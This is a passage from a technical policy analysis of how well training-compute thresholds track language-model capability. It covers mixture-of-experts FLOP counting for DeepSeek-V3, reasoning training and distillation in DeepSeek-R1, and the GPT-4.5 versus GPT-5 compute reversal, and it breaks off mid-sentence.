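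The table shows eight designs at the size the paper calls "base". SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. To get each slope, Tay and colleagues fitted a line to one design's performance against its forward-pass FLOPs at all sizes. A higher slope means that the design gains more from added compute.

| Design | Forward-pass FLOPs (transformer = 1) | SuperGLUE score | Slope, pre-training | Slope, tasks |
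|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.00 | 74.0 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GLU-Transformer (gated feed-forward networks) | 1.00 | 74.5 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| MoS-Transformer (a richer output step) | 1.00 | 73.9 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture-of-experts) | 1.11 | 74.1 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 0.89 | 70.5 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| LConv (convolutions) | 0.93 | 63.6 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
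| MLP-Mixer (a simple mixing of positions) | 1.09 | 58.1 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer (a cheaper form of attention) | 0.95 | 53.4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

At nearly equal compute, the scores range from 53.4 to 74.5. More compute did not make up for weak designs. The largest Performer scored 52.4, below the smallest standard transformer's 56.9, despite using 27 times as many forward-pass FLOPs. The SuperGLUE score of ALBERT, a design that reuses one set of parameters in every layer, fell from 62.0 to 54.1 as the model grew and its FLOPs rose ninefold.

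Tay and colleagues conclude that the best design can change with scale, but the evidence for this is thin among the strong designs. The MoS-Transformer beat the standard transformer by 1.8 points at the small size, tied with it at base, led by 1.4 points at large and tied again at the largest size, where it used 76% more FLOPs. The GLU-Transformer trailed by four points at large and led by 1.4 at the next size up. Such inconsistent leads could easily be due to chance differences between training runs. There is much stronger evidence that some designs fall further behind as scale increases.

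Designs that waste compute are a smaller concern for regulators than designs that outperform the standard transformer, which are more likely to produce a capable model that falls below the threshold. A Performer above the threshold would be regulated needlessly, but few developers would pay to train one at that scale. Tay and colleagues point out that most leading language models of the time stayed close to the standard transformer. The 21-point spread in the table therefore exaggerates the differences among the models regulators are likely to encounter.

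The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that equal loss means equal capability. Three of the models finished pre-training on the same data with the same loss, 1.61. The standard transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it moves through the layers, scored 68.0, and the MLP-Mixer scored 58.9. Tay and colleagues suggest that convolutions, for example, are poorly suited to relating one passage to another, which many SuperGLUE tasks require. The conclusion of *Small-Scale Experiments* may hold for fairly similar architectures but fail for those that lack some ability a task needs.

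### Designs that need less compute

In 2022, substitutes for attention that used less compute scaled badly. More recent designs keep some full attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of fixed size and update it at each token. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a hybrid against Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters. They built the hybrid by replacing three-quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers and kept the training setup nearly the same. Training each model on about 6 trillion tokens took roughly 2.5×10^23 FLOP.

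The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% less compute, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% less. Olmo 3 therefore needed about 1.5 times as much compute as the hybrid by the first measure and about twice as much by the second. At the end of pre-training, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU-Pro (35.7 against 31.2) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6). Further training on selected data closed the gap in code. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) also found that hybrids had lower loss than a pure-attention design on fitted curves of loss against compute.

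Mixture-of-experts models save more compute. Each layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains that a developer can make the model larger by adding experts while keeping the computation nearly unchanged.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the N in the shortcut C ≈ 6ND must count only active parameters, those that process a given token. If the router skips an expert, none of the six operations per parameter are performed for that expert. It adds nothing to the output for that token, so the error does not depend on its parameters and the backward pass has no gradients to compute for them.

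Suppose a layer has ten experts with a billion parameters each, and the router picks two per token. Training the experts then takes 6 × 2 billion operations per token, or 6 × 2 billion × D for D tokens. Counting by expert gives the same total. If the router spreads the work evenly, each expert processes a fifth of the tokens, so the ten experts take 10 × 6 × 1 billion × D/5 operations.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows how much this matters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, gives the size of its training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about

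6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) = 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0×10^25 FLOP. The European threshold of 10^25 lies between the two figures, so whether the presumption applies depends on which parameter count is used.

The hardware use confirms the lower figure. The survey reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or 1.0×10^10 chip-seconds. At a total of 3.3×10^24 FLOP, each chip would have averaged 3.3×10^14 operations per second, which is plausible. The higher total would require 5.9×10^15 operations per second, about three times the chip's peak speed even in the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used.

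Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is about 18 times too high. Their figure matches a count that uses all of the model's parameters instead of only those active for each token. This error probably explains part of the 26-fold efficiency gap they found between DeepSeek and Microsoft.

Mixture-of-experts models can reach the same loss as ordinary models with less compute, but estimates of the saving vary. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, found that mixture-of-experts models needed about a third of the compute in experiments between 10^18 and 3×10^20 FLOP. On its fitted curves, the advantage grows to more than 3.5-fold at 10^24 FLOP, but that is over 3,000 times the compute of the largest experiment. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example with a smaller saving of 40% at 10^20 FLOP, a factor of 1.7. *Generalization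 and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues that extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents, in which case the advantage should not keep growing with scale.

All these comparisons are at equal loss, so the gains they show may not be gains in capability. In Tay and colleagues' results, the base-size Switch Transformer had a clearly lower loss than the standard transformer, 1.66 against 1.75, but almost exactly the same SuperGLUE score.

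DeepSeek-V3 is a real case of the reversal in the invented two-family example. In its technical report, the base version beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, with a wide lead in code, mathematics and multilingual tasks. By the same shortcut, Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, nearly 12 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, so only the weaker model is above the European threshold. If the mixture-of-experts design accounts for a factor of 3 to 3.5, another factor of three or four must come from elsewhere, such as better data, other design changes and the five months between the two releases.

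### Public models from many developers

Researchers cannot separate the effects of design, data and method by experiment at this scale when models differ in all three, so Ruan and colleagues looked for regularities across 77 released models. They started with a table of eight kinds of benchmark score, covering general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. They used only base models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions.

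They then applied principal component analysis, a standard way to condense a table. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, then a second sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum gives weight to all the benchmarks and serves as a measure of general capability. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

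Within a family, the main component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. For any single family, a line that accounts for more than 90% of the variation is weaker evidence than it seems, because most families have only three to five models. Llama 2, for example, has three models that span a factor of ten in compute, and almost any steadily rising scores would lie close to a line. The result is more persuasive because it recurs in families as different as BLOOM, which Ruan and colleagues describe as trained on multilingual data, and StarCoder, which is trained on code.

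To test whether compute also predicts performance across model families, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more than 8.4×10^22 FLOP, the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model. They then used the curves to predict how the 30 larger models would do on tasks such as arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Curves based on the capability measures predicted well, while those based on training compute did much worse and fitted even the smaller models poorly. Ruan and colleagues think this is probably because a FLOP in one family is not comparable with a FLOP in another.

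Their remedy is to convert each model's capability into an equivalent compute, the amount a reference family would have needed to match it. They read this amount off that family's line. In the invented example, family A would need 3×10^25 FLOP to match B2's score, so B2's equivalent compute is ten times its actual compute and above the threshold. Equivalent compute would sort models much better, and a law could in principle use it. But the conversion needs benchmark scores, so developers could not apply it before the model exists.

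*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for a simpler correction, which adds a separate constant for each model family to a prediction based on compute. In the paper's comparison of prediction methods, this did slightly better than its own, more elaborate model of underlying skills. A regulator who had tested a few models from a family could estimate the family's constant and adjust for it. This wouldn't work for a new developer's first model, because the regulator would have no earlier results from which to estimate the constant.

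A constant for each model family can correct for differences between families only if all of them gain equally from added compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, provides a small test. It scores 179 models on one scale, where GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65, and estimates how capability rises with the natural logarithm of training compute in three successive Meta families. The slopes are 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, so ten times as much compute adds 0.46 points in Llama 2 but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1.

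Because of such differences, an efficiency lead of 0.3 points is equivalent to a 4.5-fold increase in compute at Llama 2's slope but a 12-fold increase at Llama 3.1's. However, each slope is based on only four models, and the researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure because they could not explain why it was so low.

Mertens and colleagues provide the broadest figures on the spread across developers. Training compute accounted for 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro performance among their 809 models and 45% for ten major developers, compared with more than 90% for the lines within families. These figures are not strictly comparable with the within-family ones, because the tests differ and because many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions that share a base model and so have the same estimated compute. But people use the fine-tuned versions, and the drop from the within-family figures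 is far too large for the choice of test to explain.

Differences between developers explain only part of the variation that compute leaves unexplained. Mertens and colleagues also compared models after controlling for compute, developer and release period. They found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would still have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the factor was 186. A regulator who knew a model's developer, release period and training compute would therefore still be quite uncertain about its score.

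### Far from a threshold and close to it

The figures from Mertens and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often the model with more compute is the less capable of two. If models' efficiency, expressed in powers of ten, follows a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. The 41-fold gap between them is 1.61 powers of ten, so one standard deviation is 0.63. The difference in efficiency between two models then has a standard deviation of 0.63 × √2 = 0.89. If one model has R times as much compute as another, the chance that it is less capable is the share of a bell curve that lies more than log10(R)/0.89 standard deviations below the mean.

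| Ratio of training compute | Chance of a reversed order, MMLU-Pro | Chance of a reversed order, MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 35% |
| 10 | 13% | 21% |
| 100 | 1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 0.8% |

The table supports both readings of the evidence. Models in use differ in compute by factors of thousands, and when the difference is that large, the model with more compute is almost always more capable. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP will correctly rank a model trained with 10^22 FLOP below one trained with 10^26. Within a factor of three of the threshold, however, the model with less compute is the more capable one in nearly a third of comparisons. These error rates apply to two models from the same developer and period. Differences between developers would raise them, while errors in the compute estimates, as with DeepSeek-V3, may have inflated the scatter used to calculate them.

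Mertens and colleagues emphasize comparisons across large differences in compute. The best model in their earliest period, Llama 2 70B, was trained with an estimated 10^23.9 FLOP and scored 30.2% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. The best in the latest period, GPT-4.5, was trained with an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP and scored 84.6%. They calculate that the added compute alone could account for the whole improvement, and conclude that scale is the main driver of progress at the frontier.

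That conclusion depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues checked it by repeating the analysis without such estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best recent model, and again found that scale dominated. But they appear to have overstated DeepSeek-V3's compute. They measure performance in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 is about 1.8. In their equation, compute accounts for 1.5 of that improvement at their figure of 10^25.8 FLOP, but only 0.5 at the correct figure of about 10^24.5. A full correction would require refitting the equation, but the check supports the claim about the frontier much less than it seems to.

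Compute can also be used to estimate how good a model could be at a given amount. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 versions of language models and estimated, for each level of pre-training compute, the score that 98% of fine-tuned versions fall below. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones from other families. The upper limit for fine-tuned versions rose with compute much more consistently.

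The limit was also fairly stable over time. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The limit was somewhat less stable for instruction-following, and it kept rising for mathematics. But taking compute into account improved the estimates less than one might expect. A single limit for models of all compute levels was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the limit that rises with compute.

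A limit of this kind suits a first filter better than an average does. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 56% on MMLU-Pro. A regulator concerned about any model that scores higher could set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP and expect to miss such a model in only about 2% of the fine-tuned versions just below it. About 98% of those just above it, however, would be covered needlessly. The 2% is also a share of all versions, including many poor ones by amateurs, and the best version of each base model is more likely to exceed the limit. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of architecture or training recipe could raise the limit at every level of compute. A regulator would discover this only after more models than expected below the threshold had exceeded the old limit.

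## Reasoning training and distillation

Reasoning models allow a cleaner test of FLOP counts as a measure of capability than a mixed set of public models does, because a developer can keep one model's architecture and change only its training. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. In both cases, a little extra training compute seems to have brought large gains in mathematics, science and programming.

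### What a training total includes

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Developers then adapt the model to its uses through a mixture of methods called post-training. One of these methods, reasoning training, relies mainly on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and each update makes successful attempts more likely.

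DeepSeek's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes one version. For each problem the model writes 16 answers, and each answer receives a reward r. The update depends on how an answer compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other twelve are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems.

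Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations, and training on it takes the usual 6N. Reinforcement learning therefore takes at least 8N operations per token, compared with 6N in pre-training.

In distillation, a "student" model can copy either the finished text of a stronger "teacher" model or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more compute per question.

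*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), an analysis by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes which of these uses regulators and researchers normally count.

| Use of compute | In the training total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Usually, though Heim and Koessler would leave it out |
| Training a student on a teacher's outputs | Yes, in the student's total |
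| Producing those outputs as synthetic data | Under the EU's AI Act, but not under the 2023 US order |
| Training the teacher | Usually not |
| Training a separate model to score attempts (a reward model) | No |
| Answering questions after release | No |

### Epoch AI's three issues

Some uses of compute add more capability than others. Between GPT-4o and o1-high (o1 set to reason at length), scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. Epoch AI estimates that o1-high's reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and argues that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Scaling laws support that argument, since with an exponent of 0.05, 10% more compute shrinks the reducible part of the loss by only 0.5%.

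OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and Epoch AI calls both that claim and the compute figure its best guesses. The comparison also combines the effects of two changes, since o1-high had further training and wrote much longer answers.

Second, developers use compute that the usual total omits. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The usual total also omits the compute used for reward models. A laboratory may generate millions of responses to train a reward model, and the reward model's quality limits what the main model can learn from it.

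The third issue is that a model can do more after training if it is given a code editor, a web browser or more computation for each answer. Epoch AI's examples are Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much better programming assistant, and OpenAI's o3, which scores far higher with tools than without. A count of training operations cannot measure these gains, however carefully a law defines it.

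According to the analysis, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, so the omissions mattered little then. Reasoning training compute has since grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at 10% of training compute and both growth rates continued, it would overtake pre-training within four to seven months.

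Epoch AI does not recommend abandoning thresholds. It expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, and it suggests using compute to choose models for scrutiny, alongside evaluations and rules for particular applications or companies. But it doubts that periodically adjusting a threshold would be enough. Adjustments could correct for steady progress in pre-training, but nobody knows how much capability each newer method adds or how the methods interact.

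### DeepSeek-R1, before and after

DeepSeek has disclosed much more than OpenAI. It trained two reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP to pre-train. It used reinforcement learning alone for R1-Zero, and several rounds of reinforcement learning and of training on selected examples for R1, which also made R1's answers easier to read. Both models have the same architecture and size as V3.

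The table compares them with V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
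| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The gains are largest where a program can check the answer. V3 already scored near the top of the scale on MMLU, and it stayed ahead of both reasoning models on IF-Eval. The large gain in mathematics does not seem to come from memorised questions, because R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 on AIME 2025, a later test, while V3 averaged 3.3.

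V3 is an imperfect baseline for measuring the effect of reasoning training, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that its post-training distilled reasoning from R1-series models. Comparing R1-Zero at the start and end of its reinforcement learning avoids this problem. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

All of this took 147,000 chip-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 to create training examples and 41,000 for R1. That added about 5% to the 2.788 million chip-hours spent on V3's whole training. The percentage increase in operations was probably smaller still. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the time is spent writing answers.

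Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives a much higher figure for R1's reinforcement learning, about 6×10^23 FLOP, or 20% of V3's pre-training. This estimate assumes that the model generated about two trillion tokens. DeepSeek's settings rule that out for R1-Zero, the larger of the two runs. It had 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, with a maximum length of 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the maximum, the run would have produced about 210 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the assumed number. *Three issues* repeats the 20% estimate in a note, so its example overstates how much compute the improvement took.

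### Compute spent on each answer

R1's performance depends on its long answers as well as its training. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it solved 61.8%, writing an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. At two operations per active parameter per token, R1's reasoning takes about 6.5×10^14 FLOP per problem. That is tiny compared with its training compute, but it recurs with every question, and the training total excludes it.

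Extra compute at inference does little for a model without reasoning training. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers to each AIME 2024 problem, the score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The answers were independent, so none could build on or correct another.

Researchers disagree about how much of reasoning models' improvement comes from training and how much from longer answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve of benchmark scores against pre-training compute for one model family, then uses it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model. The estimate is around ten times as much, with a range from one to 100. A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet attributes about half of the gain to training and half to longer answers. Toby Ord, in *How well does RL scale*, attributes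 most of the gain to longer answers. In his example, reinforcement learning brought a modest gain at a fixed length, and chains of reasoning about 30 times as long brought a much larger one.

Ord also points out that the training made such long chains useful, so their contributions are not really separable. The division hardly matters for a compute threshold, because either way a model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP might perform on some tests like an ordinary model trained with 2×10^25, and the threshold would treat the two differently. The equivalence does not hold for every capability. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined, and little on creative writing or on working out where a photograph was taken.

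### Small models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek then distilled R1 into six openly available models. It collected 804,745 examples, most of them R1-style solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and fine-tuned the models on them for two to three passes. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models.

The examples average 5,355 tokens, so one pass covers 4.3 billion tokens. The table estimates the added compute for two and three passes using the 6ND shortcut. It also includes GPT-4o and V3 for comparison.

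| Model | Compute added by distillation (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 0.8–1.2×10^20 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 3.6–5.4×10^20 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B student | 1.7–2.5×10^21 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 3.6–5.4×10^21 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 39.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 |

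*DeepSearch* (2025) reports a score of 8.3% for the smallest student's base model on what appears to be the same AIME test, so distillation more than tripled the score. For a student pre-trained on ten trillion tokens, distillation adds only about 0.1% to the training compute. Pre-training and distillation both use 6N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, so the added share depends only on the token counts.

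DeepSeek describes the 1.5B student as superior to the best closed models, but this is true only in mathematics. The student is far behind GPT-4o on science questions and programming. The 32B student matters more because it beats V3 on all three tests. Distillation raised scores across the Qwen family, but larger students still score higher than smaller ones. A higher constant had a similar effect in the invented example of families A and B.

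DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach these scores through its own reinforcement learning. It trained the base model of the 32B student this way for more than 10,000 steps, and the result scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled student. At 512 answers per step, the run generated more than five million answers, whereas distillation made two or three passes over 0.8 million examples. The distilled student probably needed less compute of its own and still scored higher, because R1's training had already found the solutions.

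### Whether the teacher's compute counts

When a model is distilled, regulators must decide whether to count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and two developers distill a teacher that took 5×10^25 FLOP to train. One student, which took 4×10^24 FLOP, is capable enough to concern the regulator, and the other, which took 10^22 FLOP, is not. Both students fall below the threshold if only their own compute counts, and both exceed it if the teacher's is added.

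If only the students' own training counts, both fall below the threshold, and the capable one is left uncovered when it should be covered. If the teacher's training counts as well, the totals are 5.4×10^25 and just over 5×10^25. Both students are then above the threshold, so the weak one is covered needlessly, and no practical threshold could separate them. Every phone-sized model distilled from that teacher would also be covered needlessly.

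One possible compromise is to count only the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, but its effect depends on the kind of distillation. R1 needed about 3×10^20 FLOP to generate the tokens in DeepSeek's examples, and more for rejected attempts, so this rule would hardly change the students' totals. It could matter much more when a student is trained to match a teacher's token probabilities throughout pre-training. If the teacher has ten times as many active parameters as the student, its forward passes take 20 operations per student parameter for each token, compared with six for the student's own training. This is a realistic case, since Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

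Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total also raises practical problems. The student's developer often does not know the teacher's figure. For example, Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on outputs from OpenAI's o3-mini, and an outside company has no obvious way to find out how much compute was used to train o3-mini. It is also unclear what should count as teaching. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data to V3-Base's pre-training, but it found many answers by OpenAI's models on the web pages it had collected. Finally, V3 learned from R1-series models and R1 reused some of V3's training examples, so adding each one's compute to the other's would count some operations twice.

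A regulator who wants to miss few capable models could treat distillation from a covered model as a reason to test the student, without adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. The regulator could exempt weak students after testing, at modest cost. This rule depends on the teacher's identity, which the student's developer usually knows, rather than the teacher's compute.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

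At much larger scale, there is weaker evidence that an OpenAI model outperformed one trained with more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that if this trend had continued, GPT-5's pre-training would have required 10^27 FLOP.

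Epoch AI attributes the reversal to the returns to post-training. Before reasoning models, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training instead spends $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but it lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

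Epoch AI, an outside group, says that the exact numbers are uncertain but that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5. The totals are very uncertain. DeepSeek-V3's compute cost about $6 million for 3×10^24 FLOP, and at that price $200 million would buy about 10^26 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, about 40 times higher. GPT-5 could have used less than either figure, so the order of the two models is better supported than either total. But a threshold misclassifies the pair only if it lies between them, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether 10^26 FLOP does.

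The order also depends on counting only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A law that counted experiments might therefore put the two models in the expected order, but regulators would have to decide which experiments belong to which model.

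### Whether more reasoning training restores the link

Epoch AI expects the reversal to be temporary. A tenfold increase in reasoning training adds only 9% to total training compute when reasoning makes up 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 when it makes up half. By then, small additions of compute can no longer produce large gains, and better models should again require clearly more compute. Epoch AI predicted that reasoning training would probably reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026, and that its growth would probably then slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year.

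A developer who finds that another FLOP of reinforcement learning helps more than another FLOP of pre-training will move compute towards reinforcement learning until the advantage disappears. Adding the two together would then be a more sensible measure of capability than it was for o1. But if developers divide their compute differently, because they have different data or want different abilities, models with the same total can still differ in capability.

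DeepSeek provides the best series of figures on post-training compute at a nearly constant model size. Post-training took 5,000 chip-hours for V3, or 0.2% of pre-training. The work on R1 took chip-hours equal to 5.5% of pre-training. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gives V3.2 the same total and active parameters. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts that model's post-training at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. If the true figure is not far above 10%, the share about doubled in the eleven months after R1. Tenfold growth every five months would have multiplied it by more than 100 over the same period.

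DeepSeek reports that V3.2 matches GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks. The model would have reached the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if DeepSeek had used roughly three times V3's training compute, so the threshold may well miss it. DeepSeek also says that V3.2 has less world knowledge than the leading closed models, and attributes this to its lower training compute. Compute may therefore still be a fair indicator of how broad a model's knowledge is, even after it has stopped being a good indicator of reasoning ability.

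The share was much larger in a 2026 case. Cursor's *Composer* page says that 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5, its programming model, went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The total is therefore 6.7 times the base model's compute, so a base of only 1.5×10^24 FLOP would bring the total to 10^25. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, a test of software repairs, Composer 2.5 scored 79.8%, between GPT-5.5 at 77.8% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 80.5%. Heavy later training went with strong performance in this case, as predicted in the reply.

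However, Composer is weak evidence about the general trend. The 85% includes further pre-training on code, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes as a separate stage before reinforcement learning, so the share of reinforcement learning alone could be much smaller. Cursor also started with an existing base model, so it had good reason to use its own compute on later training. Its split is therefore little guide to how a laboratory training a model from scratch would divide its compute.

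*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning in small models. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) is a theoretical study. It also gives pre-training the largest share, but it finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls. The experiments are thousands of times smaller than frontier training, and the two studies disagree about what happens as budgets grow. Neither supports the expectation that reinforcement learning must become most of the total.

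Large laboratories may already devote a larger share of their compute to reasoning training. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that these laboratories are concentrating on increasing compute for reinforcement learning. They have not published their shares, so the 2026 figures confirm that reasoning training has outgrown the 1% of earlier models, but not that it has caught up with pre-training.

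Reinforcement learning's share of compute might be hard to interpret even if it is large and well measured. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides this compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results. With the same total compute, a larger model gets fewer attempts or updates, so the best division depends on the model. Wilhelm recommends that developers report the division as well as the total. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that data on the returns to reinforcement learning are sparse and that the methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3.

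Distillation would remain a problem even if reasoning training grew as fast as Epoch AI expected. Suppose a laboratory uses 2×10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning, passing both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. Another developer can then fine-tune a small model on the solutions that the laboratory's model produces, using a few times 10^21 FLOP, as DeepSeek did with its 32B student. As the teacher needs more compute to find those solutions, the student's own total accounts for a smaller share of the compute behind its abilities.

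## Less compute for the same capability each year

Distillation and reasoning training are part of a longer trend. Since at least 2012, researchers have been finding ways to train equally good language models with less compute, through better architectures, data and training methods. These improvements raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability that a given amount of training compute produces. As algorithmic efficiency rises, a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability. A model as capable as one that needed 10^25 FLOP when legislators chose the European threshold may need far less a few years later, and so fall below it.

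Developers also spend more on training each year, so more of their models cross any fixed threshold. How outdated a threshold becomes depends on the speed of both trends and on whether the law is meant to cover a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models of the day.

### Estimating efficiency from published models

Ideally, researchers would measure efficiency by training models with each year's methods and comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same score. That is expensive, so most researchers instead fit an equation to existing models that predicts a model's performance from its size, its data and its release date. If newer models do better than older ones of the same size, researchers use the equation to attribute the difference to the date, then calculate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement.

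Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on three standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law that treats parameters (N) and training tokens (D) separately:
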